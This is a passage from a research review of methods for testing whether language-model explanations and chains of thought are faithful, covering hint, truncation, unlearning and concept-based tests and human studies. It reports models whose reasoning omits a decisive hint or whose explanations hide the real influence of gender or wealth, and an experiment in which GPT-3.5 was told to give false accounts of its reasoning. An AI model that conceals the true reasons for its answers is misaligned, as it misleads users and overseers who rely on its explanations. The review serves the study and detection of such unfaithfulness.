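The result also depends on which text the classifier reads. In a companion study, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. A user who sees only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements. Comparisons that use one method throughout are more informative. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned cues much more often than other models did, even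 after a correction for false positives.

### Damaging the chain of thought

A different approach is to test whether the model uses its chain of thought at all. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They generated 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each, and altered them in four ways.

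In the truncation test, Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of reasoning after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its final answer. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the full chain, the remaining sentences did not affect it. The researchers call such reasoning post hoc, meaning the model wrote it after the conclusion was settled.

In the mistake test, a second model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continues from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct share with at least four is 0.30 × 0.24 = 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the reasoning arrived at 6%, which was not among the options. The original model then chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, which shows that it was using the text.

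Both tests produce a curve that shows how often the damaged chain leads to the original answer, depending on where the damage occurs. The score is the area above the curve. It is zero if damage never changes the answer, and higher scores mean that the model relies more on the text. Four of the eight sets show the range:

| Questions | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
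|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's written reasoning changed its answer over 60% of the time in algebra, but less than 10% of the time in each of three sets of science questions. How much the model relied on its reasoning did not closely match how much the reasoning improved its accuracy. In the logic questions, the model relied heavily on reasoning that raised its accuracy by only about one point.

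A chain can score low and still describe the model's reasoning correctly. For example, a model that can answer a school science question immediately may still write down the facts it used. Lanham and colleagues accept that post hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that reasoning that affects the answer can be unfaithful. In the terms introduced earlier, truncation tests "causal" faithfulness and provides only indirect evidence of "explanatory" faithfulness.

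The mistake test has two other weaknesses. The second model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may not have contained one. The original model also writes the rest of the chain, so it can correct the mistake and still reach its first answer. The test would then count this as a failure to use the text, even though the model used the text to correct the mistake.

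The other two kinds of damage test for reasoning that the words do not express. A chain of thought gives the model more computation before it answers, which it might use for work it doesn't write down. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with rows of dots of various lengths, and accuracy did not improve. This result rules out a benefit from length alone, but a model could still do unstated work while it writes real sentences. Later research that Tutek and colleagues cite found that extra text can supply useful computation whatever its content. The choice of words might also carry hidden information, so Lanham and colleagues had another model paraphrase the beginning of the chain, without access to the question, and let the original model continue. Accuracy barely changed.

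These results describe a model from 2023, and the same study suggests why newer models would give different results. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. When adding numbers, larger models relied less on the chain, and all models relied less on it when the sums were easier. Mayne and colleagues expect that more capable models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Truncation would then change fewer of their answers, whether or not their explanations are accurate.

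Researchers still use damage tests, often together with other evidence. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps and also examines how the model's internal states change as it reasons. Like earlier studies, it includes only questions that the model answered correctly. This restriction separates poor reasoning from inability to do the task, but it leaves out the wrong answers, which developers most need explained.

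### Comparing the influences on the answer and the explanation

Another group of tests compares what affected the answer with what the explanation relies on or names. CC-SHAP (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) makes this comparison for individual words or parts of words in the input. It uses Shapley values to compute how much each one contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the wording of the explanation. The score is high if the two sets of contributions match. In the loan example, postcode would contribute most to the answer and income would probably contribute most to the explanation, so the letter that blames low income would score poorly.

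This test needs no planted hint, and nobody has to interpret the explanation. Its main weakness is that it therefore does not check what the explanation claims. For example, a model's answer and its explanation "The postcode played no part" could both depend heavily on the postcode in the input, so their patterns would match even though the explanation is false. Computing Shapley values also requires running the model on inputs with parts missing, so it has the same problem with unnatural inputs as the tests of highlights. Parcalabescu and Frank distinguish self-consistency, which is agreement among a model's outputs, from faithfulness to its inner workings.

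Matton and colleagues compare whole concepts instead, such as a person's age or wealth. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose the better candidate for a nursing job. It preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits, skills and age, but never gender.

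To find such cases systematically, Matton and colleagues use a second language model, GPT-4o, to list the concepts in each question. GPT-4o then writes new versions in which it removes or changes one concept and keeps the rest. The model under test answers every version 50 times with a chain of thought. Each concept C in question x then receives two numbers:

- causal effect = the average over the changed versions x′ of D(P(answer | x′) ‖ P(answer | x))
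- explanation-implied effect = the share of explanations, for the original and changed versions, that cite C as an influence

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the answer probabilities do not change, and about 0.19 if two equally likely answers become 80% and 20% likely. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in the question.

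One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who have both signed up to help with a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say who is "generally incompetent", and it may answer that this is undetermined. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Concept | Effect on the answers | Share of explanations that cite it |
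|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.64 | 0.00 |

Wealth moved the answers far more than anything else, but the explanations named only what the men were doing. To compute the correlation, subtract each column's average, which is 0.233 for the effects and 0.333 for the citations. Then multiply the remaining pairs and add them up:

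(−0.203 × 0.667) + (−0.203 × −0.333) + (0.407 × −0.333) ≈ −0.203

Dividing by the product of the lengths of the two lists of differences, 0.498 × 0.816, gives −0.50. The score is negative because the concept the explanations cite most had almost no effect. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 instead because their statistical model combines the data from each question with information from the others. The 90% interval runs from −0.92 to 0.28, so a score based on three concepts is very uncertain.

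The models' answers to the changed versions of the question are more informative than the score. All three models in the study almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question. When the question omitted the men's wealth, both GPT models frequently chose the man who asked for help. Their explanations had cited the ambiguity of the original question, but the question was at least as ambiguous without the wealth information. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models cautious about a question that mentioned social status, and that the explanations concealed this. GPT-3.5 was also more than twice as likely to choose the man who asked for help when that man was rich. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question, although its explanations almost never cited wealth, which had an effect of 0.28.

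Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.45, but all three of its effects rounded to 0.03. When nothing in a question changes the answer much, the correlation depends on tiny differences between effects and on information from other questions.

Across 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The intervals overlap widely, so the ranking is uncertain. Scores were lower on 30 medical questions, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.30 for Claude and 0.34 for GPT-4o. One medical question was about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

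The method works on models that are available only through a paid interface, and it can reveal influences that nobody planted. However, it depends on GPT-4o's edits, which sometimes contain errors. Matton and colleagues also acknowledge that it can fail when concepts are correlated. If a patient's age and medical history point to the same diagnosis, removing only one may not change the model's answer, so both would appear to have no effect. Tests of highlights have the same problem with film reviews that contain two positive phrases.

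### Unlearning a reasoning step

A model can still use the fact that penguins cannot fly after the sentence "penguins cannot fly" is deleted from its chain of thought, because the deletion does not remove the knowledge from the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore call damage tests measures of "contextual" faithfulness. They test "parametric" faithfulness by altering the model's weights.

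They first ask the model each question with and without a chain of thought, and keep only the questions where the two answers agree. They then split the chain into sentences and train a copy of the model to give the content words of one sentence a lower probability. The altered copy answers the question without writing any reasoning. They repeat this for every sentence, starting each time from the original model. If the answer changes for at least one sentence, they count the chain as faithful.

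The training has to remove one piece of knowledge without damaging the rest. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reuses the procedure and writes out its objective, which in simpler notation is:

loss = λ₁ · (2/β) · E[log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)] + λ₂ · K

p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the altered and original models give to the words to be forgotten. The first term falls as those words become less likely. K measures how far the altered model differs from the original on sentences taken from other questions, so it penalises side effects. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between forgetting and avoiding side effects, and β controls the shape of the first term.

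Tutek and colleagues tested four small language models on five sets of questions. The share of chains that counted as faithful ranged from 22% to 86%, and was higher than the share from the mistake test in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. They infer that tests that damage the text may underestimate faithfulness. They could be right, but nobody knows the true rate, so a higher share is not necessarily more accurate.

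Side effects of the removals could inflate the faithfulness figures. After each removal, Tutek and colleagues asked the altered model 20 other questions from the same set, and on average between 94.8% and 99.5% of its answers stayed the same. General accuracy fell by no more than 0.3 points. These side effects are small for a single removal, but a chain typically has about five sentences, and one changed answer is enough to count the whole chain as faithful. If each removal had an independent 4% chance of changing the answer through side effects alone, about 18% of chains (1 − 0.96⁵) would be counted as faithful by accident. This is a rough estimate. Tutek and colleagues point out that some of the other questions may have depended on the removed knowledge, so those changes may not have been accidents. A useful comparison would be to remove unrelated sentences from the same model and count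 how often the answer changes.

Across their experiments, stronger unlearning correlated with more changed answers (0.889). Tutek and colleagues take this to suggest that the chains are generally faithful, but stronger unlearning could also change more answers by doing more damage to the model. The altered models' new chains of thought are better evidence. When the model's answers had changed both with and without chain of thought, an LLM judge found that the new chain supported a different answer from the old one in 67% to 94% of cases. Removing the knowledge had therefore affected the reasoning as well as the chosen answer.

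An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the unlearning may have failed, the model may be able to reach the same answer another way, or the explanation may be unfaithful. Unlearning was sometimes weak. For one combination of model and question set, it reduced the probability of the target sentence by only 11% on average. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figure as a lower bound, which is reasonable only if side effects are rare. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to closed models.

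Sun replaces the yes-or-no verdict with the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. If two of five removals change it, the chain scores 0.4. This distinguishes a chain with one influential sentence from a chain with several, but accurate background sentences that were not decisive lower the score. People do not readily recognise the influential sentences. In Tutek and colleagues' user study, the effect of removing a sentence correlated at only 0.15 with people's ratings of how well it supported the answer.

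### Unfaithful or merely incomplete

The hint test counts a chain of thought as unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. Anthropic uses "unfaithful" in this sense, and so does Young, for a model that follows a hint and then invents an unrelated justification. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that "the absence of hint words alone does not prove unfaithfulness". They argue that a chain may leave out one influence and still describe others correctly, though they do not claim that all chains are faithful.

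For example, a model has to choose which of four things increases cancer risk, and it is given a hint that points to the wrong answer, fish. The model writes a long argument that fish increases the risk, chooses fish and never mentions the hint. The hint may have determined the answer directly, in which case the argument is made up. Or the hint may have led the model to look for arguments in favour of fish, and those arguments then produced the answer. In that case, the written reasoning describes the later part of the process accurately but omits what started it. The hint test gives the same result in both cases.

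Tests that act on the reasoning itself could help to separate the two cases. In the 2025 version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava apply the unlearning test to chains that the hint test has classed as unfaithful. If removing the knowledge behind an argument changes the model's answer, the argument had some influence on that answer. They also recommend tests that corrupt the chain. But neither kind of test can make up for the chain's failure to mention the hint, because a reader of the chain still can't learn that the model would have answered differently without the hint.

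Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of degrees of faithfulness allows for both views, since every explanation leaves something out. How much an omission matters depends on what the explanation is used for. A student who wants to check the argument about fish can do so without knowing about the hint. A developer who wants to know why the model gave a wrong answer needs to know about the hint more than anything in the chain, just as the refused loan applicant needs to know about the postcode. Anthropic's 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore best read as the rate at which the model's chains mentioned one decisive influence. The other 75% may still have contained some true reasons.

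## Whether people can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones

The applicant whose letter cites "low income" cannot change the postcode in the file and rerun the lender's model. Most readers likewise have the explanation and the answer but no way to test the model. Studies have examined whether people can still recognise unfaithful explanations, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers ask participants and how they decide which explanations are faithful.

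### Asking people about faithfulness

The most direct method is to ask people whether an explanation is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instructs annotators to label a chain of thought as faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. They see only the question, the chain and the answer, so they have to rely on signs such as gaps, contradictions and missing steps. These signs mainly indicate whether the argument is good, but a model can reason badly and still describe its reasoning accurately. The instructions allow a faithful chain to contain logical errors.

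Aziz asked for a faithfulness rating from one to five. Other researchers ask people whether an explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, whether they trust the system, or which part of the text influenced a later part. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed with 800 participants that these questions can produce different answers about the same text. Each participant saw one image with a short scenario, an AI verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a chain of thought supporting the verdict. Some chains were sound, while in others the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

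| Chain of thought | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust had a correlation of 0.82 with agreement and −0.45 with error detection. Park and colleagues conclude that trust mainly reflects agreement with the verdict. The first correlation supports this, but the second is ambiguous, because careful readers who find an error should also trust the system less. The effect of tone is clearer evidence that the questions measure different things. Compared with neutral wording, confident phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% but hardly changed agreement or trust.

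The experiment tested whether people notice bad arguments and did not measure whether the chains were faithful. But the low detection rate for removed steps is relevant to faithfulness, because a chain fails the planted-hint test when it leaves out something that influenced the answer.

Stated trust may also differ from behaviour. In a study by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*My, my, how can I resist you?*, 2023), 80 people guessed whether ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. They then saw predictions from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also received ChatGPT explanations based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Median trust, on a scale from −2 to 2, was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without. But seven people with explanations ever switched to the AI's answer, compared with ten without. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire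 and the differences were not significant, so this is weak evidence that trust and behaviour diverge.

Some of these explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, although the researchers had told participants that the AI used only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. Participants could therefore have noticed that these explanations were unfaithful, but none pointed it out, and most of the 23 people who commented on the explanations found them plausible.

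### Comparing ratings with a reference

Aziz compared people's faithfulness ratings with a reference measure. Eight participants used three scales to rate 100 hate-speech classifications by the language model BERT, each in four versions, for a total of 9,600 ratings. The first version showed only BERT's label, and the other three added an explanation written by a GPT model. GPT wrote the explanation independently in the second version. It was given BERT's label in the third, and both the label and SHAP scores, which estimate each word's Shapley value, in the fourth.

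The correlations between rated faithfulness and the reference were all below 0.03. Adding SHAP scores raised the faithfulness ratings by about 0.17 points but did not help participants tell which explanations matched the reference. Participants' trust ratings for wrong classifications were 96% to 98% of those for correct ones.

These results are weak evidence that people cannot detect faithfulness, because the reference was the set of words that human annotators had marked as the reasons a text was hateful. BERT may have relied on other words, as Basu and Chakraborty's results for human highlights suggest. Aziz's near-zero correlations show that participants' ratings did not follow the annotators' choices, but the ratings may still have followed BERT's actual behaviour.

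The SHAP result is ambiguous for the same reason. SHAP scores come from the classifier, so explanations based on them may have been more faithful, and participants may have been right to rate them higher. Or the scores may only have made the explanations look more technical. Telling these possibilities apart would require a reference based on the classifier, such as the measured effect of changing the words that each explanation names. The finding about trust in wrong classifications does not depend on the reference, but it concerns accuracy, not faithfulness.

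### Identifying the sentence that mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) recruited 80 people with university degrees and showed them reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written while solving school mathematics problems. Each of the 50 questions marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences. Participants had to choose the one earlier sentence whose removal would make the model write a different target sentence. The correct answers came from the model's own behaviour. Participants saw how the different sentence would begin as a hint, and high scorers earned a bonus.

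Participants were right 29.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a science background nor more time on a question improved accuracy. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct about 40% of the time.

Accuracy differed between the two models, at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3. People who were merely guessing would not be expected to score so far below 25% on average. On the Qwen3 texts, participants' expectations must have conflicted systematically with what the test counted as correct. The conflict could come from the readers or from the test, because the "correct" sentence is itself the output of a metric. Levy and colleagues define the influence of a candidate sentence c on a target sentence t as:

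c → t if and only if M(q, all sentences before t) ≉ M(q, all sentences before t except c)

M is the next sentence the model writes after question q and the earlier reasoning, and ≉ means that two sentences differ in meaning. To apply the definition, the researchers deleted one sentence and had the model write the next one again. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random variation could not cause a difference. An LLM judge then rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or less counted as a change and 8 or more as no change, and the researchers excluded the ratings in between. They checked 200 judgements by hand and found them all accurate.

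One example shows what this procedure measures. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These are the candidates:

| Candidate | Content | Counted as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A | James is doing sprints | No |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres | No |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | Yes |
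| D | "First, let's understand the components here." | No |

Deleting B has no effect on the target, probably because the question also gives the sprint length, even though B is the natural choice because it contains the fact that the target repeats. Deleting C made the model begin its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. The model might still have stated the sprint length one sentence later, but the metric covers only the next sentence. It therefore counts a filler phrase as the cause even if the phrase changed only the order of what the model wrote.

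In another question, the model has worked out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then writes, "Wait, is that right?" The metric identifies the opening words, "Okay, let's see," as the cause, because without them the model stated its conclusion instead of checking it. But the model always takes the most probable option, so if checking and concluding were almost equally likely, a tiny change in probability could have switched it from one to the other. The metric would count this the same as a large effect. It also counts some changes that leave the mathematics intact. In a question about a dance class, the model originally calculated a quarter of 16 by dividing by 4. After the deletion, it began to multiply 16 by 0.25, and the test treated this as a different sentence.

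Readers are partly to blame. In a question about sheep, the target sentence says that if Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times 20. The metric identifies "Seattle has 20 sheep" as the cause, which is reasonable. Most participants instead chose an earlier sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, but the text repeats this fact immediately before the target, so a careful reader could have seen that deleting the earlier sentence would change little.

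The experiment therefore shows that people are poor at predicting how removing a sentence will change the model's next sentence. This is a gap in understanding, because filler that a person would skip can affect what a model writes. But Levy and colleagues go too far in treating this ability as necessary for understanding the model's process. A reader could correctly identify the calculation behind the model's answer without knowing why the model restated the length of a sprint. The experiment also did not ask participants to distinguish true reasons from false ones.

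Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure how much each step in a model's solution affects the final answer. They let the model finish the solution 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. The step's importance is the change in how often the model reaches its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model writes twice, in almost the same words, that it may have made a mistake. Doubting the problem setup did not change the probability of reaching the original answer, but doubting the coordinates of one point raised it from about 52% to 94%. This method deletes nothing, so the model never has to continue from a text with a gap in it.

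Du and colleagues then asked language models to find the important steps by reading the text. Capable models beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allows. A model trained for the task came close to that limit when the reasoning led to a wrong answer, but remained far from it when the answer was right. The study did not test people, but its results suggest that the text may lack some of the information readers would need. The weak correlation in Tutek and colleagues' user study fits this explanation.

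Du and colleagues found that fewer solutions contained an important step when the problems were easy. One of the easy sets was GSM8K, which Levy and colleagues also used. Du and colleagues used smaller models for this comparison, but the result suggests that many sentences in Levy and colleagues' test may have had little effect on the final answer.

### Helpful explanations from a different model

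*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked people, "Did the AI reasoning help you understand how the model reached its answer?" The 125 participants were high-school graduates who knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from a difficult entrance examination for Indian engineering colleges, so most participants could follow an explanation but not check the answer. Each person judged whether eight answers were right, of which four were, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

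The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. DeepSeek R1 produced all the answers and reasoning traces, and GPT-4o-mini summarised the traces. DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments, either only for the answers or both for and against them. The last column below is the difference between the previous two, so a higher number means participants distinguished right from wrong answers better.

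| What participants saw with the answer | Rated helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

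V3 received only the problem and R1's answer, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct. It had no information about how R1 had reached the answer, so its argument could match R1's reasoning only by coincidence. Yet participants rated these arguments the most helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, and R1's own traces the least helpful. The question described every text as "the AI reasoning", so participants had no reason to suspect that V3's arguments were written without access to R1's reasoning.

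Palod and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences makes models good at writing explanations that feel satisfying. Differences in content and length may also have affected the ratings, since the traces contain repeated checks and remarks about how to format the answer, while the arguments were limited to 250 words. Length cannot fully explain the ratings, because the summaries had the same limit and still scored 19 points lower than the arguments. In the published example, the summary skips most of the working with the phrase "after performing the necessary calculations", while the argument shows each step of the integration. Participants may have answered the slightly different question of whether the text helped them follow the solution. If so, the high ratings show that the arguments were clear, not that participants had formed a false belief about R1's process.

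The ratings were also related to whether participants believed the answer. Those who found a reasoning trace helpful judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for those who did not. A convincing trace may have made the answer seem right, or people who already accepted the answer may have rated the trace more generously.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this for traces. Compared with no explanation, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The resulting gap between the two acceptance rates was 21.0 points, as large as the gap with two-sided explanations. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted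 answers that are wrong, was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and fell to 41.9% with traces and 43.9% with one-sided arguments.

People accepted more wrong answers than they did without an explanation only when they read one-sided arguments. The increase was about four points, based on roughly 100 judgements in each condition, so it could easily be chance. The gap in helpfulness ratings between arguments and traces is much larger, so it is more reliable. It shows that people can rate an explanation highly on a question about the model's process even when the explanation contains no information about that process.

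### Side-by-side comparisons and displayed scores

The best evidence that people respond to unfaithfulness comes from *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters using an AI assistant to choose headlines. GPT-3.5 wrote the headlines with various kinds of explanation. In some cases, the researchers told it to give a completely false account of its reasoning. Participants first rated each response separately, then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness.

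Participants ranked the deliberately false explanations below the ordinary ones, a highly significant difference. In the separate ratings, the type of response made no significant difference (p = 0.60 for trust). Most participants agreed with the statement "I trust this assistant" whichever explanation they saw. Sharma and colleagues point out that people normally see one response at a time, so their reactions in practice are probably closer to the separate ratings.

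However, Sharma and colleagues did not check which explanations were faithful. They assumed that the ordinary explanations described the model's real reasoning, and they acknowledge this as a key limitation. An instruction to lie may also produce a strange explanation. In one version, the false explanations referred to randomly chosen earlier articles instead of similar ones, so readers could see that the material was irrelevant. Several participants gave irrelevant information as a reason for distrust. The rankings therefore show that people can pick out an explanation designed to be false, but they may have done so because it was implausible. A stricter test would use two equally plausible explanations, only one of them faithful, such as "postcode" and "low income" with similar supporting detail.

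Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, told participants how faithful each explanation was, so they did not have to judge this themselves. The participants, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, saw images with highlighted regions that supposedly explained a model's classification. Each explanation had a very low faithfulness score, such as 0.05, or a very high one, such as 0.95, and highlighted either the region an expert would look at or an irrelevant one. The researchers invented the models, highlights and scores so that they could vary faithfulness and fit with prior knowledge separately. Participants recommended or rejected each model on a scale from −2 to 2.

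Doctors and students did three tasks. The doctors were the experts on chest X-rays. The students were the experts at telling male from female monarch butterflies, because the researchers taught them, but not the doctors, what to look for. The researchers taught both groups how to tell monarchs from a similar species.

People who knew the subject gave a lot of weight to a highlight's position even when its faithfulness score was low. A low score means that the highlight gives little information about the model, so its position should hardly matter. When the score was high, doctors rated an X-ray model 1.81 points higher if the highlight covered the relevant part of the lung. When the score was low, the difference was 1.11 points. For students who had learned about the butterflies, the differences were 1.50 and 1.05. The score had less influence on the doctors than the position did. Raising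 it from low to high added 0.82 points when the highlight was in the right place and 0.11 when it was not, and neither effect was significant after a correction for multiple tests. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats", referring to the faithfulness score.

Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is weaker. Across the two tasks with a lay group, a high score raised trust by 0.09 to 0.80 points, and only the largest effect, from doctors looking at unfamiliar butterflies, was significant. Since doctors gave the score more weight when they could not judge the highlight themselves, subject knowledge probably matters more than profession.

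Experts who review a model's explanations in medicine and lending can recognise a medically or financially sensible reason, which helps them check the decision. But the same knowledge may lead them to accept a sensible reason as the one the model used, even when a number on the screen indicates that it probably isn't.

### Across models and across explanations

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found that plausibility and measured faithfulness rise together, at least across models. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model, each before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The models answered questions and then explained their answers.

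To measure faithfulness, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on the original question and on a version with a few words changed so that the correct answer was different. They copied the model's internal values from the first run into the second, one word position and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy restored the original output. They did this for both the answer and the explanation, which produced two maps of which internal states mattered. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 if they have the same pattern. GPT-4o judged plausibility by answering six questions about each explanation, with human-written explanations as a guide.

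Plausibility and faithfulness had a positive correlation across the six models on both datasets where the researchers compared them. One was e-SNLI and the other was ComVE, which is about statements that contradict common sense. Yeo and colleagues urge caution because there were so few models. Their results for accuracy suggest why the two properties might rise together (faithfulness scores are multiplied by 100):

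| Model | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI faithfulness | ComVE accuracy | ComVE faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 59% | 8 | 52% | −6 |
| 2B, instruction-trained | 64% | 11 | 69% | 44 |
| 9B | 82% | 26 | 68% | 24 |
| 9B, instruction-trained | 90% | 41 | 91% | 40 |
| 27B | 91% | 34 | 86% | 39 |
| 27B, instruction-trained | 90% | 39 | 95% | 51 |

The correlation between accuracy and faithfulness, calculated from these figures, is about 0.98 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on ComVE. More capable models probably write better explanations and also connect them more closely to their answers. If so, plausibility could rise with faithfulness across models without indicating whether any particular explanation is faithful.

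The result also depends on the faithfulness metric. The largest instruction-trained model has the highest activation-patching score on ComVE but the second-lowest score under CC-SHAP, which compares input contributions instead. Neither metric checks whether what the explanation claims is true of the model.

Plausibility and faithfulness can be correlated across models but not across individual explanations. As an invented example, suppose that three models each write four explanations, and each explanation receives a plausibility rating from 1 to 10 and a faithfulness score from 0 to 1.

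| Model | Four explanations (plausibility, faithfulness) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | (2, 0.1), (2, 0.3), (4, 0.1), (4, 0.3) | (3, 0.2) |
| Medium | (4, 0.3), (4, 0.5), (6, 0.3), (6, 0.5) | (5, 0.4) |
| Strong | (6, 0.5), (6, 0.7), (8, 0.5), (8, 0.7) | (7, 0.6) |

The three averages lie on a straight line, so the correlation across models is 1. Within each model, the correlation is zero. For example, the strong model's explanations with a plausibility of 8 are no more faithful on average than those with a plausibility of 6. If a researcher pooled all 12 explanations and ignored which model wrote them, the correlation would be about 0.73, and all of it would come from differences between the models. In general, for models with equal numbers of explanations:

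total covariance = covariance of the models' averages + average covariance within the models

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, and dividing it by their standard deviations gives the correlation. In the example, the second term is zero.

Noise can widen the contrast between results within and across models. Yeo and colleagues averaged 100 examples per dataset for each model, which cancelled out much of the noise in individual scores. A weak relationship within models could therefore be hard to detect from single ratings even when the relationship across models is obvious.

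A lender choosing between two models could reasonably use a correlation across models, if larger studies confirm it. The applicant has only one letter, and needs to know whether a model's more convincing letters are more likely to be faithful. The evidence on this is weak. Aziz's near-zero correlations come from a single classifier, but the study used human highlights as the reference. Tutek and colleagues asked participants to rate how well each reasoning step supported the answer, not whether it was faithful. To answer the applicant's question, researchers would need to have people rate the faithfulness of many explanations from one model, and test each explanation against that model's behaviour.

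## Whether explanations help people and models predict behaviour

In a simulatability test, an observer reads a model's explanation and predicts the model's answer to a related input, and the researcher compares the prediction with the real answer. The test can reveal when an explanation misleads people. For example, a reader who believes the letter blaming low income would wrongly expect the lender's model to approve the same applicant on a higher salary. Faithfulness ratings are not checked against the model's behaviour. Tests that plant hints or delete words do check behaviour, but the researcher decides what the explanation implies, whereas in a simulatability test the observer decides this before anyone has seen the result.

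### Precision and generality

Many earlier studies showed observers an explanation of a model's answer and asked them to predict that same answer, which the explanation may give away. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) instead tested whether explanations help observers predict a model's answers to related questions, a property they called counterfactual simulatability. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there, so its explanation was misleading about its behaviour despite being factually correct.

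In their method, a language model writes related questions, and C* is the set of those to which the explanation implies an answer. Then:

- precision = the share of questions in C* on which the observer's forecast matches the model's answer
- generality = 1 − the average similarity between two questions in C*

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten related questions, and the model gives five of those answers, its precision is 5/6, or 83%. Its generality is higher when the six questions differ more from each other.

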